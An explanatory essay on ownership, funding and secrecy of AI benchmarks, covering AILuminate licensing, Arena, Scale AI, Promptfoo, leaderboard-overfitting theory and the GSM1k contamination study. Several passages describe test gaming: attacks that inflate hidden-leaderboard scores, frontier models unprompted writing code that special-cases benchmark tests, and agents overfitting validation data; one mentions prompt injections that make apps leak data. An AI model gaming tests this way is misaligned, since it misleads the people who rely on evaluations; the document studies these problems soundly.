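# Who owns AI evaluations, and what private and paid-for benchmarks do to safety science

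## Who owns AI evaluations and how they are paid for

An AI evaluation is any systematic test of an AI system. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In others, experts probe a model for weaknesses, or volunteers attempt a task with a model's help. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose products, and safety researchers rely on them to judge whether a model is able or inclined to do something dangerous.

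For years academics wrote most of the well-known benchmarks and put them online for anyone to download. Many benchmarks still work this way, but a growing number of owners keep their questions secret, license them or sell testing as a service. Some of these owners are AI companies whose own models are tested on them. Secrecy helps keep the questions out of the vast amounts of internet text that language models learn from. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. But outsiders cannot find errors in a test they cannot see, and whoever pays for a test may influence what it measures.

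### One question and four rights

Suppose a caseworker who helps people claim food aid writes a test question. It asks whether a household of three that has lost one of its two wages has to report the change this month. The caseworker also writes the right answer and a note on which incomplete answers deserve partial credit. A testing company buys the question for a flat fee and adds it to several hundred others. When a new model comes out, the company's software sends it the question, collects the reply and passes the reply to a grader, which may be a person, a simple matching program or another AI model. The grade goes into an average that appears on a public leaderboard next to the developer's name.

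Different parties can hold at least four rights to an evaluation. The first is ownership of the question, which belongs to the caseworker until it is sold, and then to the testing company or a client that ordered the set from it. The second is the right to see the question and its answer. An owner can show them to an auditor without selling anything, and can sell a licence to run the test without showing the answers. The third is the right to run the test on a model of one's choice. The fourth is the right to publish the result, which may belong to someone who never saw the questions.

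MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, divides these rights up in an unusually explicit way. Its benchmark AILuminate checks whether chatbots give unsafe replies to more than 24,000 specially written prompts, half of them public and half private. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, the suite comes in four versions:

| Version | Prompts | Prompt licence | Grading model | Public results allowed |
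|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Creative Commons (CC BY 4.0) | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | Private | Yes |

A developer can run the practice prompts as often as it likes and tune its model against them, but may not publish the results. With the official test, the developer may publish the grade but may not see the prompts. MLCommons describes the demo prompts as a 10% random sample of the official test, yet it offers them under an open licence and lists the official prompts as confidential. Either a tenth of the confidential set is public, or the sample comes from the matching practice pool.

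MLCommons uses its trademark to control what people publish about its benchmark. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* say that publishing unofficial results is "strictly prohibited", and forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks. Taken literally, the ban stops a researcher from reporting how a model answered the demo prompts, even though their licence lets anyone copy and adapt them. Trademark law probably does not reach that far. A trademark owner can stop people from passing off a result as official, but ordinarily cannot stop them from stating a fact. Researchers without a lawyer might still withhold their results to avoid a legal dispute.

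### Degrees of secrecy

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, split every benchmark into two parts. Benchmark content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a reply to the key and the formula that combines the grades into one score. Benchmark design is the account of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. The caseworker's question about the lost wage is content. The claim that a high score shows a model is fit to advise food-aid claimants is part of the design, as would be a study comparing the model's advice with that of trained staff. An owner can hide one part and publish the other. The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university applicants, keeps its live questions confidential but publishes its test specifications and its studies of how well scores predict college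 grades.

Benchmarks vary in how much of their content is secret. Anyone can read the prompts, model outputs and scoring in HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests. Some owners publish the questions but withhold the answers, as with 300 questions in GAIA, a 2023 benchmark for AI assistants. A private test set has questions the public cannot see. It is called semi-private if some outside parties have still been exposed to it, which is hard to avoid when testing commercial models.

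When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, testers reach it through an API, a channel by which other people's programs send text to the model and get text back. Each call delivers the full wording of a question to the developer's machines, where the developer may log it. Truong and colleagues contrast a server, which can store every item, with a student taking the SAT, who is unlikely to remember much of the paper. The tester keeps the answer key, which gives some protection, though the developer's staff could work out many of the answers. A contract can require the developer to delete the questions it receives, but the tester has little means of checking that it has done so.

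Testers can keep their questions hidden from a model's developer by running the model on their own hardware. This is straightforward with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but rare with the strongest commercial ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, therefore keeps two hidden sets. It uses a semi-private set for commercial models and saves a private set for a contest in which the entrants' programs run without an internet connection.

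Testers fear contamination, which occurs when questions or answers, or close copies of them, reach a model through its training data or during the test itself. For instance, a model with web access might look up the answer key. Truong and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the result is what memorisation would produce.

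Secrecy also limits how outsiders can check an evaluation. Repeating an evaluation means running the same test again, which requires the right to run it. Auditing it means inspecting the questions and answers, which the owner must allow. Replicating a result means testing the same ability with new questions. Researchers can do that without anyone's permission, but they need a published design clear enough to write new questions from, and the money to write them.

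Auditing and replication catch different faults. If the answer key gives the household ten days to report its lost wage and the law gives it thirty, every replication will return the same wrong score, while an auditor who knows the law would see the mistake at once. Replication would show whether the score depended on the particular few hundred questions chosen, which the auditor could not easily tell.

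### What the owners charge

Developers own some of the tests used on their models. OpenAI, for instance, wrote and released HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in 2025. An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does, regardless of who owns the questions. A developer that runs a university's benchmark on its own model is therefore doing a first-party evaluation. Universities own HELM and many older benchmarks, and nonprofits such as MLCommons own others. Governments own a few, including the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which keeps its test data from the companies it examines, often even after the evaluation is over. Evaluation vendors, companies that sell tests, test results or testing services, are a newer kind of owner.

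A client can commission a benchmark and keep the rights to it, as OpenAI did with most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built. Vals AI, a vendor that tests models on legal, financial and other professional work, licenses questions instead. Its published scores come from private test sets, according to its *About Vals* page, so that nobody can train a model to the test. For most of its benchmarks, Vals AI has also described an open validation set that shows what kind of questions it asks, and a larger private validation set that it licenses to companies for internal use. Vals AI has to keep the licensed questions separate from those behind the public scores, because otherwise a lab could pay to see the test questions in advance.

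The price of such a licence is not public. The investor-research firm Sacra reports in its *Vals AI* profile that Vals AI has no public pricing page and negotiates each contract, charging a subscription for the platform plus fees that depend on how much testing the customer does. Its customers include developers of large models and businesses that use them.

MLCommons publishes its membership prices. Its *Get Involved* page lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with 500 or more employees, plus a one-time initiation fee of the same amount, so the first year costs $180,000. A company with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 a year and $18,000 on joining. Academics and individuals join free. The page also carries a notice that dues would rise on 1 June 2025. The figures may already include that increase, since MLCommons' *Join Our Community* page had listed the smaller fee at $15,000.

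Paying companies get influence as well as access, since they can submit benchmark results, give input on future plans and vote. A large nonprofit or government body pays the same $90,000 but cannot vote, while academic members can vote without paying. Non-members can still join the working group responsible for AILuminate, so a critic of its list of hazards can at least take part in discussing which risks to measure. MLCommons asks developers interested in the official AILuminate test to get in touch, and its page for technical users lists no price.

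The Storage Performance Council, which runs benchmarks for data-storage equipment, charges separately for using a testing toolkit and for filing a result. According to its *Full Member* price list, members pay $4,000 for an unlimited toolkit licence or $1,000 for a limited one. Filing a result costs another $1,000. Companies outside the council cannot buy the toolkits.

Access fees like these come on top of the cost of computing, which can be high when a model works for hours on each task. Developers sometimes cover the computing cost for evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but declined payment for its evaluations. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but free access is still a weaker one, because an evaluator that depends on it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

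### Arena, Scale AI and Promptfoo

The company now called Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its site type any prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the project, described the whole platform as open source in its May 2024 policy, from the web page to the ranking code, so that anyone could "clone, audit or run another instance".

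In spring 2025 the team turned the project into a company called LMArena. On 21 May 2025 LMArena (2025) announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets. Four months later it began to sell testing. LMArena's announcement, *AI Evaluations*, offers model developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on the votes of the site's users, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. It mentions "flexible pricing" for nonprofits and open-weight models but gives no figures. Sacra reports that customers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

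LMArena raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, including the new money, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, the company's law firm. That was three times its valuation seven months earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* attributed the demand to competition among AI labs, which want to know how to improve their models. By October, the company's valuation had risen to $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

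Revenue grew faster still, from an annualised $30 million in January to more than $100 million in June, a figure the chief executive announced (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). An annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year, so the company had not necessarily received $100 million. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on consumption and does not recur automatically. It would fall if the labs tested less.

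The company has promised that the money will not stop it from evaluating all models by the same method, keeping the leaderboard free and keeping important datasets public. It has nevertheless become less open in some ways. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that the evaluation and ranking code is open source and that the company releases "a fraction of the data", whereas the 2024 policy covered the entire platform. Outsiders cannot check the votes that Arena keeps, though they can recompute rankings from those it releases.

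Under the same policy, control over whether a score is published depends on whether the model is already public. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. A developer with an unreleased model can have it tested under a false name, receive the result privately, withdraw it, and try several variants. Some developers have used this option far more than others. Arena also gives these developers users' conversations, with personal details removed, to help them improve their models, so they receive something close to training data as well as a score. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the business to television ratings because the company gathers the public's preferences and sells them to the labs. Since October, Arena has also published an Alignment Index, intended to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use, so a company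 that depends on the labs for revenue is now involved in measuring safety.

Scale AI first built a business preparing and selling training data for model developers, and it now also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank those developers' models on undisclosed questions. Truong and colleagues warn that a benchmark owner who sells access or advice may shape the benchmark, perhaps subtly, in favour of paying clients. They present this as a risk and do not document a case at Scale AI, but an outsider would have trouble documenting one because both the questions and the thresholds are hidden.

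In June 2025 Meta bought a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. That values the whole company at roughly $29 billion, which matches Sacra's figure. Scale AI's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Meta now owns almost half of the company that compiles the SEAL leaderboards, on which its own models compete. Without votes, Meta is limited in what it can order Scale AI to do, but it still gains when Scale AI does well, and Scale AI has a reason to keep its largest shareholder happy. According to press reports at the time, Google and OpenAI cut back their business with Scale AI soon afterwards. They seem to have been concerned mainly about the confidentiality of their training data, and the same concern presumably extends to test results.

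OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because Promptfoo makes a testing tool, and its users bring their own questions. The tool tries attacks on an AI application, such as hidden instructions that trick it into leaking data, and reports which ones succeed. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire the company, without naming a price, and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. By then, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also said it would continue to build the open-source project.

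The promise has some value even if OpenAI later changes its mind, because anyone can keep and modify the code already released. But it does not require OpenAI to write new tests for weaknesses that its own models share, or to keep support for competitors' models up to date. If OpenAI neglected this work, users would have to notice and do it themselves.

Several of these companies share investors. a16z led Arena's seed round and also invested in Promptfoo and Vals AI. According to a16z's *Investing in Vals*, Vals AI limits runs on its private test sets to guard against gaming. a16z has also backed model developers, including Mistral, so an evaluator can be independent of every lab it tests and still share an investor with one of them.

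### Copyright, contract and trade secrecy

Owners have three main legal tools for controlling a test, and each protects something different. Copyright covers the wording of a question as soon as someone writes it down, but not the fact or idea behind it, so researchers can lawfully replicate a test by testing the same knowledge in new words. Under American law, tests and their answer material are among the few kinds of commissioned work that a client can own from the outset, provided that both sides sign a written agreement. Without that agreement or a later written transfer, the freelance caseworker would still own the copyright in the question about the lost wage.

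The MATH dataset illustrates what copyright can and cannot do for a benchmark. MATH is a collection of 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021 and which became a standard test of mathematical ability in language models. In January 2025 Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, disabled its main copy after a takedown notice from Art of Problem Solving, an American company that publishes mathematics textbooks and hosts contest problems and solutions. A takedown notice is an allegation, and a website that acts on one avoids liability without a court ruling on who is right. The takedown came far too late to remedy contamination, because the problems had been online for years and models had already trained on them. Other copies also remained in circulation, including a selection of 500 problems that many labs use.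 The immediate effect was on researchers who wanted to repeat or audit a published result and could no longer get the dataset from its usual source.

A contract can restrict more than copyright can. It can forbid a customer to train on the questions, show them to anyone or publish a score, regardless of who wrote the questions. But it binds only the parties who agreed to it. If a customer leaks the questions, the owner can sue the customer but will usually have no contractual claim against a developer that later collects them from a public website.

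Trade secrecy fills part of that gap. It protects information that has commercial value because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can also apply to an outsider who acquires the information knowing that someone stole it or broke a confidence. Unlike copyright, it can cover a scoring method or an answer key of bare facts. Protection ends when the information becomes generally known, so the owner of a secret test has a legal as well as a scientific reason to refuse an auditor who will not sign a confidentiality agreement. An owner who sends valuable questions to a developer through its API, with no agreement about what the developer may do with them, will also find it harder to argue later that the steps to keep them secret were reasonable.

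## What theory says about keeping a test secret

### How a hidden test wears out

A developer can learn about a test without seeing its questions, because every score contains some information about them. Suppose the food-aid test has 300 questions, and nobody outside the testing company ever reads one. A developer submits ten variants of a model, each of which would get 50% right on an unlimited supply of such questions. On any particular 300 questions, their scores vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 2.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. If the developer reports only the highest score, it will report 54.4% on average for a model whose true score is 50%.

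The extra 4.4 points could easily pass for progress, even though nobody has cheated. The inflation is smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same questions, as variants of one model usually do. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls to about 3.1 points. A longer test also reduces it, but the company would need nearly 6,000 questions to bring the 4.4 points down to one.

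A cheaper method is to pick the winner on some questions and score it on others. Splitting the test in half removes the inflation, but leaves only 150 questions for the final score, which raises the standard error to 4.1 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting the questions many times and combining the results, which wastes fewer questions. The evaluator must still decide which score to publish, a choice Arena leaves to the developers of unreleased models.

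If the developer fixes all the variants in advance, the inflation grows only slowly as more are tested. With k variants and n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), so the likely error grows as √(log k / n). On the 300-question test, the best score from 300 equally good variants would average about 58%, less than four points above the best from ten.

A developer that uses earlier scores to design a later submission can inflate its score much more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a yes-or-no test, the attacker submits random answer sheets and keeps those that score above half. The final sheet gives each question the most common answer among the kept sheets. Each kept sheet matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and taking the most common answer combines these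 advantages. The error now grows as √(k/n), without the logarithm. After 300 random sheets on 300 questions, the final sheet would score about 71%, although its author would get 50% on fresh questions.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

An evaluator can blunt the attack by releasing less information. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, say two percentage points, and keeps a record of the best score so far.
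2. When a submission arrives, the evaluator computes its score privately.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step, and it becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise the evaluator just repeats the old record.

If the published record moves only in two-point steps, it can rise at most about fifty times, however many submissions arrive. The developer therefore learns only which submissions set records and at what level. This feedback can take few possible forms, so there are few models the developer could have ended up with, and the evaluator can treat them almost as if they had been fixed in advance. A smaller step reveals more about the test, while a larger one hides real improvements. For k submissions and n test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the best step size keeps the error in the published record to at most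 the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee is weak for a short test. With 300 questions and 300 submissions, the formula gives an error bound of about 34 points, before any constant factor. The Ladder did much better in its inventors' tests. They ran their attack against 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the algorithm that sets its step size from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. The bias was no larger than the best of the same number of random submissions would show by luck, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but it doesn't show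 that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting in that contest.

The protection weakens if one developer can pose as several. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer that tests several models under false names in effect holds several accounts.

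*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different way to protect a test. The developer has a training set that it can study freely, and the evaluator keeps a holdout set from the same source. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, an algorithm called Thresholdout computes the accuracy on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training-set figure. The developer could have computed that figure itself, so it learns only that the holdout figure is close. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In theory, the number of queries an evaluator can answer is exponential in the size of the holdout set, provided that the number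 that overfit is no more than roughly the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on random data, with 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 attributes per example. The labels were unrelated to any attribute, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored more than 63% on the ordinary holdout set. With Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, and the analyst still found a good classifier when they made 20 of the attributes informative. They used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover these results. An owner of matching public and private prompts, such as MLCommons, could use the same idea by confirming a developer's practice score unless the score on the private prompts was clearly different.

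### How much overfitting happens in practice

Machine-learning researchers reused the same public tests for years without such safeguards, and the damage was smaller than the worst-case theory suggests. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, write that this deeply surprised them. When other researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 11–14%. Models that led on the old test mostly led on the new one too, so *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

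Experiments with AI research agents can test this explanation. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents search for better models on eight datasets. On all eight, telling an agent only whether each attempt beat its previous best worked at least as well as giving it full scores. The agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. The overfitting therefore seems to have come almost entirely from access to the data, not from the scores. But the researchers changed the instructions at the same time as the access. The validation sets in the main runs also had at least 5,000 examples, and a 300-question test would be much easier to overfit.

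A leaderboard that reports many things at once is also easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers tests with several criteria, which readers may weight as they like. Many more submissions can then be best under some weighting, and each new best reveals something about the hidden questions. The number of questions needed grows as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but rises to the order of √k once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k.

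Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each of their entries combined two existing models, with a random rule choosing which one answered each prompt, and a final entry combined the successful rules by majority vote. This final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard published only new overall records, and in 95% when it published category scores for every entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten in every category. The attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, more than most evaluators would accept from one developer. Still, although a safety test that reports each hazard separately is more useful to readers than one that gives a single grade, it needs more questions to stay reliable.

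Automated search might make that many submissions without anyone intending an attack. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three frontier models repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a measured score. Nobody prompted them to game the test, but some of the resulting code checked for the benchmark's particular cases and ran well only on those. The paper derives a score inflation of order √(k/N) for N test cases, the same rate as in Blum and Hardt's attack. The result depends on programs being able to tell test cases apart, which should be harder when the cases are secret.

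An evaluator could test the central prediction by checking in its own logs whether the gap between a developer's published score and its score on fresh questions grows with the number of submissions. None of these methods stops a developer from recording the questions. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model, so a commercial model could take each test only once. They recommend competitions with a steady supply of new tasks, and they did the work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions.

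### How randomness and secrecy change a developer's effort

Economists and computer scientists have also studied how an evaluator's rule affects what people do before they are tested. In Braverman and Garg's *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), an evaluator publishes a rule, and applicants can then pay to appear more qualified. In one example, applicants have marks from 1 to 100 and deserve to pass if they have at least 50. Each extra mark costs a third of what a pass is worth, so nobody will buy more than two. The evaluator can sort everyone correctly by setting the pass mark at 52, because applicants with 50 or 51 will buy the marks they need, and an applicant with 49 would need three. But the qualified applicants who buy marks are wasting money, and with one applicant at each mark, the total waste equals the value of one pass.

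Now suppose the chance of passing rises gradually, from zero at 48 marks to one third at 49, two thirds at 50 and certainty at 51. An extra mark never gains an applicant more than it costs, so nobody buys any. The expected number of wrong decisions is two thirds. If a wrong decision is as bad as wasting the value of a pass, this rule is an improvement. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to change their marks.

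The applicants in this model know the odds, so the result supports randomness more than secrecy. It applies better to an evaluator that draws fresh questions from a large pool for every run than to one that reuses a fixed secret set. Truong and colleagues apply the result to hidden tests that change between runs. They also review models in which a fixed hidden rule backfires. Groups that share their results can work out more of the rule than others can, and an evaluator that misjudges what people believe about its rule may end up with a less accurate rule.

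The evaluator also has to keep its word. Once nobody is buying marks, it would make fewer mistakes by going back to a sharp pass mark of 50, but applicants who expect this will start buying marks again. A testing company that promises fresh questions is similarly tempted to save money by reusing old questions once developers have stopped trying to learn them.

The assumption that adapting to the test never makes anyone better is doubtful for AI developers. It holds for a developer whose model memorises 300 answers, but another developer, expecting a food-aid test, might train its model on thousands of benefit cases and produce a better adviser. A rule that discouraged such training would do harm. An evaluator can distinguish memorisation from real improvement by testing the same ability with new questions before and after the developer adapts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took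 a less direct approach, comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading labs had publicly reported with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign of gaming, but this is weak evidence because a lab can train for a benchmark it never reports.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies secrecy about how much each part of a test counts. One of its motivating cases is the U.S. News ranking of American law schools, which published its weights. Some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median admission scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates. In the model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks and knows which is easier for it. The principal, who sets the rewards, wants both tasks done but doesn't know which the agent finds easier. If the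 weights are published, the agent neglects the harder task. The principal can instead announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random, so that an agent who dislikes risk works on both tasks as insurance.

A developer might find it easy to stop a model from explaining how to build weapons and hard to make it respond well to suicidal users. If the developer did not know which would count for more, it would have a reason to work on both. This argument requires that the developer knows better than the evaluator how hard each task is for it, that the developer dislikes risk enough, and that the evaluator values balanced effort enough. Ederer and colleagues prove that if any of these conditions fails, some scheme with published weights does better, because the evaluator has to compensate the developer for the risk that hidden weights create.

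The assumption about risk is the hardest to defend when applied to AI companies. A developer that can test privately and withdraw bad results keeps its lucky scores, so it may even welcome uncertainty. Economic models also differ on the effect of risk aversion. In Ederer and colleagues' model, it makes hidden weights more attractive, but in *Opaque Contracts* (2023), the value of opacity shrinks towards zero for a wide class of problems as agents become more risk-averse.

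In Ederer and colleagues' model, the agent always knows what the tasks are. The model therefore somewhat supports publishing a benchmark's design while hiding its content, but it doesn't support hiding the list of hazards. An evaluator could test the model by publishing the scoring weights for some randomly chosen groups of hazards and withholding them for others, then comparing how evenly developers improve across the hazards in each group.

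### The evaluator as a paid agent

In the models so far, the evaluator wants an accurate score, but a company also has to make money. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a client's AI model and can either report it plainly or play it down. If it reports the fault plainly, it will lose the client with probability p, along with future profits of V. If it plays the fault down, the truth will come out with probability q, and it will lose other business worth L. If it considers only money, it should report plainly when qL is greater than pV.

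Suppose the client is worth $5 million in future profit and has a 40% chance of leaving if the evaluator is honest. Honesty then costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the evaluator's reputation has to be worth more than $40 million to keep it honest. If outside auditors raised that chance to 25%, the threshold would fall to $8 million.

Besides testing fees, a company such as Scale AI could lose sales of training data, a conflict of interest that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. Even an evaluator that charges nothing could lose access to models, because developers may cut off researchers who probe them, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

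Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays. A developer that pays the whole bill still has no way to punish an unfavorable report if a regulator assigns the evaluators. When the developer chooses, results may be biased even if every evaluator is honest. A developer that commissions ten honest 300-question tests and publishes only the best score gains the same 4.4 points as one that submits ten variants to a single test. Repeat business adds to the pressure on evaluators, because they have more to lose from upsetting a regular client than one they will never see again. But an evaluator that has tested a developer's models for years probably knows better where to look for problems.

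Reputation is a sufficient check on an evaluator when its mistakes come to light quickly and the people who rely on its results can turn to another evaluator. A leaderboard for coding models comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since programmers soon notice if the top model writes poor code. Tests for rare and catastrophic risks don't meet them, because an evaluator could wrongly conclude that a model can't help make a biological weapon, and years might pass without anyone finding out. Keeping the test secret makes such a mistake even less likely to be discovered.

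Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, but before 2008 the issuers of securities paid for their own ratings, and the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI evaluators to these agencies and simulates a market in which evaluators depend on revenue from the developers they rank. With simple rule-following agents, the market became slightly more concentrated, though chance could easily explain the change. With language models as the agents, it became less concentrated, but the gap between scores and satisfaction widened. Only two runs used language models, so the simulation provides only weak evidence.

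There are still good reasons to let developers pay for tests of their own systems. They have the money and benefit directly from learning about faults they can fix. Users would be slow to pay for results that anyone can read free once they are public. Without developers' fees, many tests would depend on philanthropy or would not happen. But developers who pay can favour lenient evaluators, and they have little reason to commission tests of risks that neither customers nor regulators ask about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how they work.

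Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how industrial plants got their environmental auditors. Each plant in the treatment group was randomly assigned an auditor instead of hiring its own. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and their work was occasionally rechecked. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the legal standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment.

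Researchers could run a similar trial on AI models, assigning evaluators at random for some and letting the developer choose for others. If the theoretical model of paid evaluation is right, evaluators chosen by the developer should report fewer faults, especially when the developer is a large and regular client. Without a trial, researchers could still check whether clients tend to leave after a bad report, but they would need to know who paid whom and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators disclose how they were paid, any bonuses tied to results and any confidentiality agreements. Testing whether payment keeps some risks from being measured at all would be much harder, because there are no scores to compare for tests that nobody commissioned.

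## Controlled experiments on leaked tests and partial graders

Outsiders rarely know whether a model saw a test's questions in training, because most developers keep their training data secret. To get round this, researchers can write questions that no model has seen and compare the scores with those on the old ones, or they can train models themselves and decide what to leak. Two researchers have also used a simulation to look for favouritism in graders.

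### GSM1k, a matched test from 2024

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a model's GSM8K score came from having seen the problems. They worked at Scale AI, which paid people about $180,000 to write and check a matching test, GSM1k.

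The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one, which cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. After a further audit, the team kept the 1,205 problems whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size.

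The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 from GSM8K, which suggests the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both.

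Zhang and colleagues ran more than 60 models on both tests, and then repeated the comparison with a second prompt that used different worked examples. These are some of the results, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
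| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral family did worse on the new questions at almost every size. Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barely dropped. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error of the difference is about two points, and the second prompt changed some results by more than that. So the pattern across a family is better evidence than any single model's result.

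A drop in score on the new questions does not prove that the old ones leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to drop further, as they would if they had been trained on it, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it did not assign the wording an especially high probability, perhaps because its developers trained it on similar problems or picked whichever version did best on the test. A leak also does not always cause a drop, since a strong model may have been trained on the old questions and still be able to solve the new ones. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

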